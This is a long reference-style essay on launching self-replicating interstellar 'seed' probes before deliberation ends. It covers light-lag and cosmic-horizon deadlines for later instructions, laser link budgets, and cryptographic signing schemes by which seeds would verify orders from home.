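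Because β is less than 1, 1/β is greater than 1, so the lag is always positive and W is always less than T. A seed therefore waits at its target for less time than people deliberated at home, though a fast seed at a near star waits almost as long.

The formula also works for a craft whose speed changes, if the lag is defined as the year of arrival minus D. Messerschmitt and colleagues considered a ship that accelerates at Earth gravity for half the journey and brakes at the same rate for the other half. On long trips, it arrives about two years after light that left at launch, whether the target is 1,000 or 10 million light-years away. Any message sent more than about two years after launch therefore arrives after the ship has landed. They point out that gentler acceleration, or coasting in the middle, would let the ship receive later messages in flight.

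Most of a fast seed's ageing may happen after it arrives. At 99 per cent of light speed, a trip of 1,000 light-years takes 1,010 years by clocks at home but only about 142 on board. If T is 1,000 years, the seed then spends 990 years at its destination, where its machinery ages at the ordinary rate.

The people at home may also want to know what a seed has found before they decide what it should do. Its first report reaches them in year D/β + D at the earliest, and substituting that for T in the formula gives W = 2D. The seed must therefore wait at least two years for every light-year of distance, whatever its speed. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) proposes such a wait for systems where probes discover complex life. The probes would report home and await instructions from Earth, either after building a factory and exploring the system or without doing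 anything else. Barlow's first targets are within about 20 light-years, so the wait would last at least 40 years at the farthest of them, compared with at least five million years in Andromeda.

### How much time an early launch saves

Suppose that home had kept the same probe until deliberation was over. It would leave in year T with its instructions on board and arrive in year T + D/β. A seed can start work once it has both reached the target and received the message, so it starts in year D/β or year T + D, whichever is later. If it had to wait on site, it starts in year T + D, and the saving over the late launch is D/β − D, which equals the lag. If the message caught it in flight, it starts in year D/β and the saving is T. In general,

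time gained = the smaller of T and D(1/β − 1)

When the seed has to wait, the seed plan sends a message from home in year T, and the other plan sends a probe that same year. The seed therefore saves only the difference between their travel times, which is small if the probe travels near light speed or the target is close. Longer deliberation does not increase the saving, because once the seed has arrived, each extra year of debate only adds a year to its wait.

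Later travellers could benefit in the same way. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) describes colonization probes that build receivers so that uploaded people (minds running as software) can follow as streams of data. Once a receiver is in place, they could leave in year T and arrive D years later, without a late probe to carry them.

The lag is also the time people can spend on debate without delaying the probe's work. Barlow's probes would fly at a hundredth of light speed, which allows 99 years of debate for every light-year travelled. That makes about 426 years for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, and 1,980 years for a star at 20 light-years. If people deliberated for 1,000 years, their message would overtake the probe bound for the farther star about halfway there, and the deliberation would cause no delay. If a seed flew to the same star at 99 per cent of light speed,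 any debate longer than about ten weeks would delay its work.

The speeds that help most in a race with rivals therefore leave the least time to save. Braking adds a little more time. A probe that slows down at a steady rate covers half the distance it would have covered at cruising speed, so a century of braking adds 50 years to the lag. On a trip of 1,000 light-years at 99 per cent of light speed, that would raise the possible saving from 10 years to 60.

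Comparing the seed with an identical probe is fair only if engines have stopped improving. If the late probe can fly faster, at a speed β₂, a seed that is already waiting saves only D(1/β₂ − 1), and the seed's own speed no longer matters. A seed still on its way might arrive after the late probe. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculates what happens if top speeds keep doubling every 15 years, as he finds they did on average between 1804 and 2015. Waiting for a faster craft then leads to an earlier arrival for any journey that would now take more than about 22 years. For a journey of 100 years, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive after about 55. People who deliberated for those 33 years and then launched a probe would reach the star about 45 years before a seed sent at once. Heller does not claim that the growth will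 continue, and it cannot continue near light speed.

### Building during the wait

A seed can also save construction time. Suppose that it takes B years after landing to build a working industry. A late probe has to do all of this after it arrives, in year T + D/β. A seed that waits on site can do some of it before the message comes, and each year's worth of building that it finishes early is another year gained. It cannot finish more than W years' worth, or more than B. If the launch rules permitted every kind of construction, the formula would become

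time gained = the smaller of T and D(1/β − 1) + B

The gain still cannot exceed T, since launching T years earlier cannot finish the same work more than T years sooner.

Estimates of B differ widely. Sandberg allows about 40 years to bring a new system's resources into use. Barlow assumes 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and its factory sending out new probes, partly because he starts from heavier and more familiar machinery. For a seed that reaches Alpha Centauri at 99 per cent of light speed and waits out a 1,000-year deliberation, making the flight in advance saves 16 days. Building in advance would save 40 years on Sandberg's figure and almost all of the 1,000 on Barlow's.

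A dormant seed may carry out only a little of this programme, so the realistic gain is far smaller. The base considered earlier, with 1,000 square kilometres of collectors, was worth between five and six years of growth. At 99 per cent of light speed, even that is more than the time saved by the flight for any target within about 500 light-years.

### Six journeys and two deliberation times

The table uses distances of 4.3 light-years to Alpha Centauri, from Heller, and 2.5 million light-years to Andromeda, from Messerschmitt and colleagues. All other entries are in years and exclude building time. A negative wait means the message arrives while the probe is still in flight.

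| Target | β | Lag behind light | Wait if T = 1,000 | Gain if T = 1,000 | Wait if T = 1,000,000 | Gain if T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 0.5 | 4.3 | 995.7 | 4.3 | 999,995.7 | 4.3 |
| Alpha Centauri | 0.99 | 0.043 | 999.957 | 0.043 | 999,999.957 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 light-years | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 light-years | 0.99 | 10.1 | 989.9 | 10.1 | 999,989.9 | 10.1 |
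| Andromeda | 0.5 | 2,500,000 | −2,499,000 | 1,000 | −1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Andromeda | 0.99 | 25,253 | −24,253 | 1,000 | 974,747 | 25,253 |

Saving travel time is no reason to send a seed to Alpha Centauri. The machine would have to stay within its limits for a thousand years so that development could begin four years sooner, or 16 days sooner at the higher speed. Anyone who sends one there must want to keep rivals out or have some building done in advance.

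The entries for a million years at Alpha Centauri need a correction because stars drift. Neighbouring stars commonly move at 30 kilometres a second relative to each other, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, the star would be roughly 100 light-years away after a million years. The message would then take about 100 years to arrive and a late probe at half light speed about 200, so the seed would gain about 100 years instead of 4.3. It would also wait about 90 years longer than T, because the rule that W never exceeds T holds only while the distance stays fixed.

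For the star at 1,000 light-years, the scheme works best when T is 1,000 years and the probe flies at half light speed. The seed and the message then arrive together in year 2,000. A probe launched after deliberation would arrive in year 3,000, so the seed saves the entire deliberation time without having to wait at the star. If people deliberate for a million years instead, the seed still saves only 1,000 years and must hold the system for the other 999,000. At 99 per cent of light speed, it saves ten years in either case. By Christiano's rough estimate of the value lost to delay, saving 1,000 years preserves a millionth of the total value, and saving ten years preserves a hundred-millionth.

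A seed sent to Andromeda at half light speed saves all of T, even when people take a million years to decide. The message catches up with it in year 2,000,000, a million light-years out, with three million years of flight left. If the seed receives the message, it arrives with instructions, so no idle machine has to be restrained at the target. On Christiano's figure, a million years are worth about a thousandth of the total value, the largest saving in the table.

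At 99 per cent of light speed, a seed bound for Andromeda also saves the whole of a 1,000-year deliberation. After a million-year deliberation, it saves about 25,000 years and waits for 975,000. That is a much smaller gain than at half light speed, but slow seeds are not better, because they arrive much later. The half-speed seed lands in year 5,000,000. A civilization that deliberated for a million years and only then launched a probe at 99 per cent of light speed would reach Andromeda in about year 3,525,000, almost a million and a half years before the seed.

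## How the expansion of the universe limits late instructions

Andromeda and the Milky Way belong to the Local Group, 55 galaxies that gravity holds together. Seeds anywhere in this group can always receive messages from home. Beyond it, space expands while a message is on its way, and a message that leaves too late never arrives, however long the seed waits. (Except where a source is named, the derivations and figures in this section are the reference's own.)

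### The event horizon

Distant galaxies are receding from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, a constant dark energy fills space and makes the expansion speed up. In the long run, the distances between groups of galaxies will double every 12 billion years.

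Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. Dividing an ordinary distance by a(t) gives the comoving distance, which stays nearly the same for any given galaxy. Today the two distances are equal. Once space has doubled in size, each comoving light-year spans two ordinary ones, so light needs two years to cross it. Light that leaves home at time T will therefore cover a total comoving distance of

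R(T) = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from t = T to infinity

Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, this total is finite even though the light travels forever. Ord calculates that it is 16.5 billion light-years for light leaving today. Cosmologists call the boundary at that distance the event horizon. Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe.

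The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, where light from galaxies reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. We see them as they were long ago, but nothing that leaves home now can ever reach them.

The event horizon is farther away than the distance at which galaxies recede faster than light, about 14.4 billion light-years, though people often confuse the two. Ord explains that light can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance, because the expansion of space also carries the light outward and it sometimes catches up with them.

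### A deadline for every target

Instructions that home sends in year T can reach only seeds less than R(T) comoving light-years away. A probe that leaves home in the same year at almost the speed of light can reach nearly all the same places. Seeds therefore cannot carry late conclusions much farther than a near-light-speed launch at the end of deliberation could. Launching earlier can put machines beyond R(T), but the instructions will never reach them.

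Relay stations do not change this, because they can strengthen a fading signal but cannot make it overtake light that left home at the same moment.

Each target outside the Local Group has a last date for sending instructions, which depends only on its distance. With Ord's values for the contents and expansion rate of the universe, instructions must leave home within about 500 million years to reach a seed 16 billion light-years away, and within 8.5 billion years to reach one 10 billion light-years away. The deadline is about 48 billion years from now for a seed one billion light-years away, and about 100 billion years from now for the Virgo cluster, some 50 million light-years away.

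A message sent just before the deadline would take an extremely long time to arrive. By Ord's figures, even light leaving today would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within the horizon and 100 billion years to reach 99 per cent of them. He warns that signals reaching the edge might be too thinly spread and stretched to detect, so the practical deadlines are probably earlier.

The earlier formula for when a message overtakes a probe in flight still works if we replace years with the comoving distance light covers in them. Let τ be the comoving distance that light could cover during the deliberation. If a seed keeps a constant speed β relative to the galaxies it passes, the message draws level when light leaving at launch would have covered τ/(1 − β). That figure cannot exceed 16.5 billion light-years, so the message never catches a seed that keeps flying if

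τ > (1 − β) × 16.5 billion light-years

For probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, this happens if people deliberate for more than about 170 million years. At half light speed, people have nearly 12 billion years to decide.

### What each year of delay costs

Light that leaves a year later is always a light-year behind, so the affectable universe currently loses about one light-year of radius per year. Ord puts the yearly loss at about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the volume. For short delays, the share lost is roughly three times the lost radius divided by the whole radius. For longer ones, the exact expression is

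share lost = 1 − (R(T)/R(0))³

After a billion years of deliberation, the radius will have shrunk by about 0.97 billion light-years. The loss is slightly under a billion because space expands in the meantime, so light crosses fewer comoving light-years per year. The share of the volume lost is then 1 − (15.53/16.5)³, or about 17 per cent, which Ord rounds to 20 per cent in his table.

| Deliberation time (years) | Share of light-reachable volume lost | Galaxies lost |
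|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00002% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | about 3 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 17% | about 3 billion |

Delay puts an enormous number of galaxies out of reach, but they are a tiny share of the total for any period of deliberation that people are likely to plan. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really." A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what a civilization does in each galaxy by just one part in 5 billion. He thinks that even waiting tens of millions of years might not matter much proportionally.

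The same comparison applies to the risks of launching seeds. If deliberation takes a million years, launching early preserves at most about one part in 5,000 of the reachable region. Launching early is then not worth it for reach alone if it adds more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of ruining the whole outcome, for example because the seeds' restraint fails everywhere. For a thousand-year deliberation, the acceptable risk is about 1 in 5 million. These limits don't include any losses to rivals.

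### What slower seeds can still gain

Seeds travelling well below light speed fall far short of the event horizon. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at half light speed can coast to at most 1.24 billion parsecs, or about 4 billion light-years. He puts the horizon at 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light-years, a little less than Ord's figure because he uses somewhat older cosmological values.

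The probe covers only about a quarter of light's distance, not half, because expansion slows it down. The galaxies ahead are already moving away from home, so the probe passes each one more slowly than the last. Once it is well below light speed, its speed relative to its surroundings falls in proportion to 1/a. Each comoving light-year also gets longer, so its comoving progress falls in proportion to 1/a². If space expands exponentially at a constant rate H, light covers a total of c/H, while a slow probe with starting speed v covers

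∫ v e^(−2Ht) dt = v/(2H), taken from t = 0 to infinity

For v = c/2, this is a quarter of light's distance.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far coasting probes could travel at three speeds and estimated how many galaxies they could reach at each. The table adds this reference's own figures for light, the share of the volume, and how long the home civilization can deliberate before the most distant seeds are out of range.

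| Launch speed | Farthest reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach | Share of light's volume | Longest deliberation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 1.8% | 21 billion |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million | 12% | 11 billion |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 65% | just over 2 billion |
| Light | 15.4 | 6.3 billion | 100% | none |

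The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. With Ord's cosmological values, the limit for half-speed seeds rises from 21 to about 23 billion years. Either way, the home civilization could deliberate for longer than the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, before any half-speed seed was out of range of its signals.

A civilization limited to such speeds can therefore extend the reach of its late decisions by sending seeds now. Its later instructions will eventually apply everywhere the seeds can reach. If it instead waits and then launches probes at the same speed, they will not get as far, because space will have expanded in the meantime. After a billion-year wait, probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 97 million galaxies instead of 116 million. At 99 per cent of light speed, they could reach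 about 3.4 billion instead of 4.13 billion. In both cases, sending seeds first saves the roughly 17 per cent of the original volume that waiting would lose.

The gain almost disappears for shorter deliberations. Half-speed seeds add about 20,000 galaxies to the 116 million if people deliberate for a million years, and about 20 if they deliberate for a thousand.

Even the larger gains from launching early depend on engines not improving. A probe launched a billion years from now could reach as far as a seed launched today at half the speed of light if it travelled at about 53 per cent of light speed. A probe launched in a million years would need only about 50.003 per cent. A civilization that expects to learn anything about propulsion while it deliberates should not launch slow seeds to distant galaxies merely because expansion will put those galaxies out of reach.

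Seeds could travel further by stopping to refuel. According to Sandberg, probes travelling at half the speed of light that stop every billion years to get back up to speed can reach 2.31 billion parsecs. That is 86 per cent further than a coasting probe, and it opens up more than six times the volume. For probes at 80 per cent of light speed, stopping adds only about 60 per cent to the distance. Sandberg thinks each stop would need fairly modest resources, because only one probe, or a few spares, has to leave again. But the launch rules would have to let the seed build a launcher at every stop, since it might need to leave before any instructions arrived.

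Ord notes that escaping the Milky Way from Earth's position requires about 0.2 per cent of light speed, so a civilization limited to lower speeds may be confined to its own galaxy, where cosmic expansion sets no deadline for sending instructions to its seeds.

### How far away a seed can hold a conversation

The expansion of the universe limits how far light can reach, so the maximum distance at which a seed can receive instructions is shorter if it has to report home first.

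Consider a seed that is already in place at comoving distance D. Its report has to cover D to get home, and the reply has to cover D again. The two journeys follow one another, so together they must fit within the distance that light can still cover from the moment the report leaves. If the report leaves today,

2D < 16.5 billion light-years

which puts the limit at about 8.2 billion light-years. A sphere with half the radius has one eighth of the volume. Ord derives the same boundary for spacecraft that travel out at light speed and then come back or send home a final report, and estimates that it encloses about 2 billion galaxies. A civilization can in theory send craft twice as far, but once they pass the halfway point, no signal from them can ever reach home.

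A seed launched today has to make the outward journey as well. If it could fly at light speed, the flight, the report and the reply would each cover D, so the limit would be a third of the horizon distance, or 5.5 billion light-years. That is only one twenty-seventh of the volume. A slower seed uses up more of the available time in flight. If it keeps a constant speed β, the condition becomes

D(1/β + 2) < 16.5 billion light-years

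At half light speed, the limit is a quarter of the horizon distance, or 4.1 billion light-years, and a sphere of that radius contains 1/64 of the volume within the horizon. A seed that coasts loses speed on the way, so its limit is about 3.5 billion light-years.

These limits assume that people at home reply at once. If they study the report first, the distance light could have covered in that time must also be subtracted from the 16.5 billion light-years. A million years of study would make almost no difference, but a few billion would shrink the region noticeably. People who want to base their decision on reports from the seeds should therefore expect to govern a much smaller region than they could with one-way instructions.

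Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies could still exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before expansion separates them about 150 billion years from now. After that, instructions from home could reach only seeds in its own group.

### What would change if dark energy changes

All these distances depend on how dark energy behaves in the future. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. ΛCDM sets w at −1 for all time. Ord explains that any constant value between −1 and −1/3 would give roughly similar results, because expansion would keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies would ever be within reach. But if w were above −1/3, the horizon would vanish and light from home could eventually reach any galaxy. A message could then catch up with any seed, although the seed might have to survive for an extremely long time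 to receive it. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms in a "Big Rip", and the home civilization might have much less time to deliberate.

The strongest recent evidence that dark energy varies comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona and measures how far apart they tend to be. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs at one separation, now about 490 million light-years. Astronomers can use that separation as a ruler to work out how fast space expanded at different times.

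In March 2025, the DESI team published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies). According to volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news article, the DESI data alone differed from a constant dark energy by 2.3 standard deviations. Adding observations of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, raised this to 3.1. Including supernovae as well gave between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

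Later evidence is mixed. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise DESI result from July 2026 moved one part of the evidence back towards ΛCDM. Two months later, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) described a new supernova catalogue that again favours changing dark energy. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling in *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that she was "very convinced" by the evidence that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

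If dark energy is fading, the effect on seeds depends on how far it fades, which cannot be determined from present measurements because they cover only the past. A slight weakening would push the event horizon outward and give home more time to instruct distant seeds. If the acceleration eventually stopped for good, there might be no horizon. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch". The collapse would set a final deadline for every message, including those to seeds within the Local Group.

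Another possibility is that the acceleration is not real. The Czech article describes "timescape" cosmology, whose supporters argue that the expansion only appears to accelerate when astronomers average it across a lumpy universe. The DESI team does not adopt this view, but if it is correct, the argument for a horizon at 16.5 billion light-years no longer holds.

The radius lost each year depends less on how dark energy behaves. As long as there is a horizon, light that leaves a year from now will fall about one light-year short of light that leaves today, however far away the horizon is. If the horizon were twice as far away, a year's delay would lose half as large a share of the reachable volume. Fading dark energy would therefore weaken the already small case for launching seeds early to reach galaxies before expansion carries them out of range.

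Better measurements should arrive soon. The full analysis of DESI's first five years, covering more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027. The European Space Agency's Euclid telescope, which also maps galaxies to study dark energy, released its first large set of images and catalogues in November 2026. The data products that cosmologists need will follow in June 2027 (Aussel, 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

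## Receiving an instruction and checking that it is genuine

A seed can act on an instruction only if it can pick the signal out of the starlight and confirm who sent it. Researchers have studied reception over interstellar distances in some detail, though mostly for probes that report home. Checking the sender is a job for ordinary cryptography, applied over much longer times than its inventors had in mind. (Except where a source is named, the calculations and the rules for seeds in this section are the reference's own.)

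### A link to a nearby star

Every beam of light spreads, at an angle proportional to its wavelength λ and inversely proportional to the transmitter's width. By the time it has travelled a distance d, the light covers a disc whose area grows with d², and the receiver catches only what falls on it. Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes*, gives a formula for the number of photons caught, which can be written as

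photons per second = P D_t² D_r² / (4 × 1.22² × h c λ d²)

Here P is the transmitted power, D_t and D_r are the diameters of the transmitting and receiving telescopes, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light.

In Hippke's main example, a probe at Alpha Centauri sends 1 kilowatt of violet light from a one-metre telescope to a 39-metre telescope on Earth. The probe emits about 2.2 × 10²¹ photons each second, and 1,860 of them would reach the telescope if nothing blocked them. Dust between the stars absorbs six, and Earth's atmosphere stops about a quarter of the rest, which leaves 1,369. Hippke finds that each of these could carry at most 1.81 bits, or about 2,480 bits per second in total, after accounting for background noise and a detector that registers only half the photons that reach it.

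A photon can carry more than one bit because its arrival time also conveys information. Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison (2020), in *Technological Challenges in Low-mass Interstellar Probe Communication*, aim for 10.9 bits per photon with very short, sparse pulses. In their design, about 80 per cent of pulses deliver no photon, so 83 per cent of the transmitted data is redundant, which lets the receiver reconstruct what is missing. A seed would need similar redundancy in the instructions it receives, because a single wrong bit makes a digital signature fail.

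The two diameters play the same part in the formula, so the link also works in reverse. If home sent 1 kilowatt from a 39-metre telescope to a one-metre telescope at Alpha Centauri, 1,860 photons would again arrive each second. A signed order of the kind described below is about 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. At one bit per photon, the seed would receive it in seven minutes, with home using about half a joule per bit. Sending from home suits small probes because the large equipment can stay at home. In the other direction, the craft that Messerschmitt and colleagues consider has a transmitter of only 100 square centimetres, so a receiver dedicated to it on Earth needs 1.5 square kilometres of collecting area to get one bit per second.

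Uncertainty about where to aim may add more to the power needed than distance does. The beam in this example is only about a million kilometres wide at Alpha Centauri, narrower than the Sun, and home may not know which asteroid the seed has landed on. To cover everything within three times the Earth–Sun distance of the star, home would need about 700,000 times the power, or 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, suggest placing the receiver so that it stays still relative to its star and the sender has to track only the star.

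The seed's telescope also has to point almost straight at the Sun. Hippke would block most of a star's light with a mask inside the telescope and a filter that passes only a narrow range of wavelengths. Lubin (2016), in *The Search for Directed Intelligence*, points out that a laser puts all its light into such a narrow range that it can far outshine a star at those wavelengths.

### The same link to Andromeda

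Andromeda is about 580,000 times as far away as Alpha Centauri. The number of photons received falls with the square of the distance, so the same equipment would deliver about one photon every six years.

Larger telescopes quickly make up for this. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) notes that the data rate rises with the fourth power of telescope diameter if both telescopes grow by the same factor. Hippke and Forgan calculate that a gigawatt transmitter and two 100-metre telescopes could send about 100,000 bits per second to Andromeda. The rate would drop below 1,000 bits per second at 33 million light-years and below one bit per second at about a billion. However, they assume X-rays with a wavelength of one nanometre, which present-day mirrors focus poorly. With near-infrared light, which has a wavelength a thousand times longer, the link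 to Andromeda would deliver about 160 photons per second.

A bigger transmitter would be easier to detect, but its narrow beam would be hard to aim. According to Lubin, a 100-gigawatt laser array ten kilometres wide would look from Andromeda like a star of magnitude 17, which a modest amateur telescope can pick up. Its beam there would be only about 33 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Home would have to aim at where the seed's star will be in 2.5 million years, using observations that are already 2.5 million years old. An error of one kilometre per second in the star's measured velocity would make the beam miss by 17 light-years.

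Home could instead broadcast the order by light to the whole galaxy. If the beam covers a disc 200,000 light-years across and must deliver one photon per second to a receiver one kilometre wide, the transmitter needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or two billionths of the Sun's output. Sending the order would take nine days and use as much energy as the Sun emits in a millisecond and a half. With a filter as narrow as the one Messerschmitt and colleagues propose, sunlight would add only about one stray photon every four minutes. A civilization that had enclosed even a tiny part of its star could easily power such a broadcast, but each seed would need a kilometre-wide receiver.

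### Signals that reach a seed in flight

A seed flying away from home receives photons less often, and each one has less energy. The rate and the energy both fall by the Doppler factor given earlier, so a seed at half light speed receives a third of the power that a stationary receiver would get at the same spot, and a seed at 99 per cent of light speed receives about a two-hundredth.

The craft's motion also changes the wavelength of the signal. In *A Starshot Communication Downlink*, Parkin (2020) designs a link in which a craft flying away at a fifth of light speed transmits at 1.02 micrometres and Earth receives the signal at 1.25. The receiver also has to allow for small errors in speed. Messerschmitt and colleagues find that a 1 per cent error in the speed of a craft like Parkin's shifts the received frequency by 1.6 terahertz, which is 160,000 times the width of their filter. In *Challenges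 in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes*, Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison (2018) propose sending the craft a short message to correct for its actual speed. A seed could search for the right frequency itself, but a small seed has little room for a telescope in flight and may have to rely on home to repeat the message.

### Building a receiver before any instructions arrive

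A kilometre-wide film of aluminium, a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would weigh about two tonnes without its frame. An asteroid could easily supply that much metal, but a 30-gram replicator could not bring it. Even for a nearby star, it could not carry a one-metre telescope of any present design. The replicator would have to mine and refine metal, shape it into accurate optics and make sensitive detectors before it could receive anything.

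A probe must therefore do some development before it receives any instruction, and the launch rules have to permit this, even though machinery that can build a precise mirror a kilometre across can also build many other things.

A seed might need less construction if it used its star as a lens. A star's gravity bends light that passes close to it and focuses that light far out on the other side. Hippke and Forgan calculate that a one-metre telescope at 600 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would collect as many photons as an ordinary telescope 76 kilometres wide. A seed at a Sun-like star could send a small telescope out to the focus on the side of the star opposite home. It would have to keep the telescope precisely aligned for the whole wait and pick the signal out of the glow of the star's outer atmosphere.

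In Richard Ngo's short story "Succession", a probe has to build its own receiver after it arrives. It weighs a few hundred kilograms when it lands in a distant galaxy. It takes several years to make its first copy, and half a century passes before there are enough copies to start on specialised equipment. Its biggest project is a space telescope to receive a transmission from its makers. The transmission contains all the software that was too large to carry, including a more intelligent version of the probe's own mind.

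A reader objected that the probe could surely have carried the software, since a gram of DNA can store a billion terabytes. Ngo calculated that an extra gram would take 100 million kilograms of antimatter, assuming a billion kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of probe and one survivor in every hundred launched. He added that this was a small share of what the whole probe required, and that having to build a telescope might slow the probe down more than the extra mass. He concluded that beaming the software was probably a mistake in the story. Another reader then suggested that the telescope could receive improvements discovered after the launch, and Ngo adopted this as the official explanation.

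Published estimates support the first reader. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) calculates that data stored in matter at 10²³ bits per gram and sent at a tenth of light speed carries about 10¹¹ bits per joule. To match that over the distance to Alpha Centauri, an X-ray beam would need telescopes one kilometre wide at both ends, and a near-infrared beam would need telescopes 1,000 kilometres wide. *Inscribed Matter Communication* (2016) cites an earlier result that, over 10,000 light-years, sending a message in matter can take about 10¹⁵ times less energy than sending it by radiation.

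The second reader's point matters more for seeds, because the outcome of the deliberation does not exist at launch. The builders can load the seed with designs, software and libraries, then transmit only what they could not know in advance. If people at home choose one of the stored plans, a few thousand bits may be enough, not counting the signatures. If they settle on something that nobody foresaw, they may have to send far more, and the seed would need a better receiver or have to wait longer.

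### How a seed recognises a genuine order

Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can send a message to a seed. The commenter in the exchange with Christiano suggested signed orders but did not explain how they would work. Standard cryptography provides most of what such a scheme needs.

Home first generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the signing key secret and puts the verification key in every seed. The verification key can be public, since nobody can feasibly calculate the signing key from it. A rival who captured a seed and took it apart could check orders but not forge them. If the seeds instead relied on a shared password, the rival could command all the others.

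The signatures may have to stay secure for thousands of years. Most signatures in use today depend on problems such as factoring very large numbers, which a powerful quantum computer could solve. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a method that depends only on a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a short string of bits and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. With 256-bit hashes, it works as follows:

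1. Home picks 256 pairs of random numbers as its signing key. The verification key is a list of the hashes of all 512 numbers.
2. To sign an order, home hashes it, which gives 256 bits. For each bit, home reveals one number from the matching pair: the first number if the bit is 0, the second if it is 1.
3. The seed hashes the order for itself, hashes each revealed number, and checks the results against its list.

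If a forger altered the order, about half of its hash bits would change, and the forger would need numbers that home has never revealed. Each set of pairs is safe for only one order, because a second order would reveal more of the numbers. Ralph Merkle, another computer scientist, found a way to combine many sets in a tree of hashes, so that the seed has to store only the hash at the top. With a million sets in the tree, each signature is about 17 kilobytes.

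Finding one hidden number by trial and error could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If each attempt erased a single bit at 3 K, the search would use more energy than 20 billion Suns emit in their lifetimes. A quantum computer could in principle find the number in about 2¹²⁸ steps. Builders who worry about this can use 512-bit hashes, which square the number of steps but make the signatures about four times as long.

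Mathematicians might still find a flaw in the hash function. As a precaution, the seed could require two signatures based on unrelated methods, and people at home could replace ageing keys by sending a signed order. The order would reach every seed before any forgery sent later from home, since both travel at light speed. However, a forgery sent from somewhere closer to the seed could arrive first.

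A rival might record a genuinely signed order to switch off the defences and replay it centuries later. To prevent this, home gives each order a sequence number and names the seeds it applies to, and a seed rejects any order whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. If order 9 arrives straight after order 7, order 8 is missing, and the seed can wait for home to repeat it. Home can also send signed orders through relay stations that it doesn't fully trust. A relay could hold back an order, but changing it would invalidate the signature.

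Home can also divide the power to give orders among several people or institutions, though those it chooses will hold that power for a long time. Suppose there are nine signing keys and a seed obeys only orders with at least five signatures. (Five signatures of 17 kilobytes, plus the order itself, make up the 100 kilobytes assumed earlier.) If each key independently has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves obtain five or more is about 0.09 per cent. The same calculation applies to keys lost by accident, so home is also unlikely to lose five or more, which would leave too few to give orders.

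### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever made it had the key and that nobody has altered the order since. It does not prove that anyone deliberated well, or at all, before issuing the order. It also does not prove that the signers acted freely, because five keyholders under threat produce the same signatures as five willing ones.

The contents of a signed message might be dangerous too. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that if a message from aliens is so complex that people need computers to display and understand it, nobody can make it safe with certainty, and cautious recipients would have to destroy it. A seed's builders can limit this danger because they choose the format of its messages in advance. If the seed accepts only selections from a list of stored plans, the worst possible order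 is the worst plan on the list. If it accepts new software, Hippke and Learned's argument applies almost unchanged, and a signature is the only protection. In "Succession", the transmission replaces the probe's mind and later changes its motivations, so anyone who controlled the transmission would control the probe completely.

### When an attacker controls home

This is the danger behind Christiano's main objection to beaming out instructions. He also mentioned that people at home might go wrong without any attacker, but found attack more concerning because it can happen at home or abroad. An attacker who captured home could use valid signatures to command every seed that takes orders from it, but would have to capture independent colonies one by one.

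Dividing the keys helps much less against a coup than against thieves. The figure of 0.09 per cent holds only if thefts are independent, whereas a coup could capture all nine keyholders at once. A 1 per cent chance of such a coup during the deliberation would be about 11 times the risk from separate thefts, and appointing more keyholders in the same society would barely reduce it. To reduce it much, the keyholders would have to live far apart and under different governments, perhaps around different stars.

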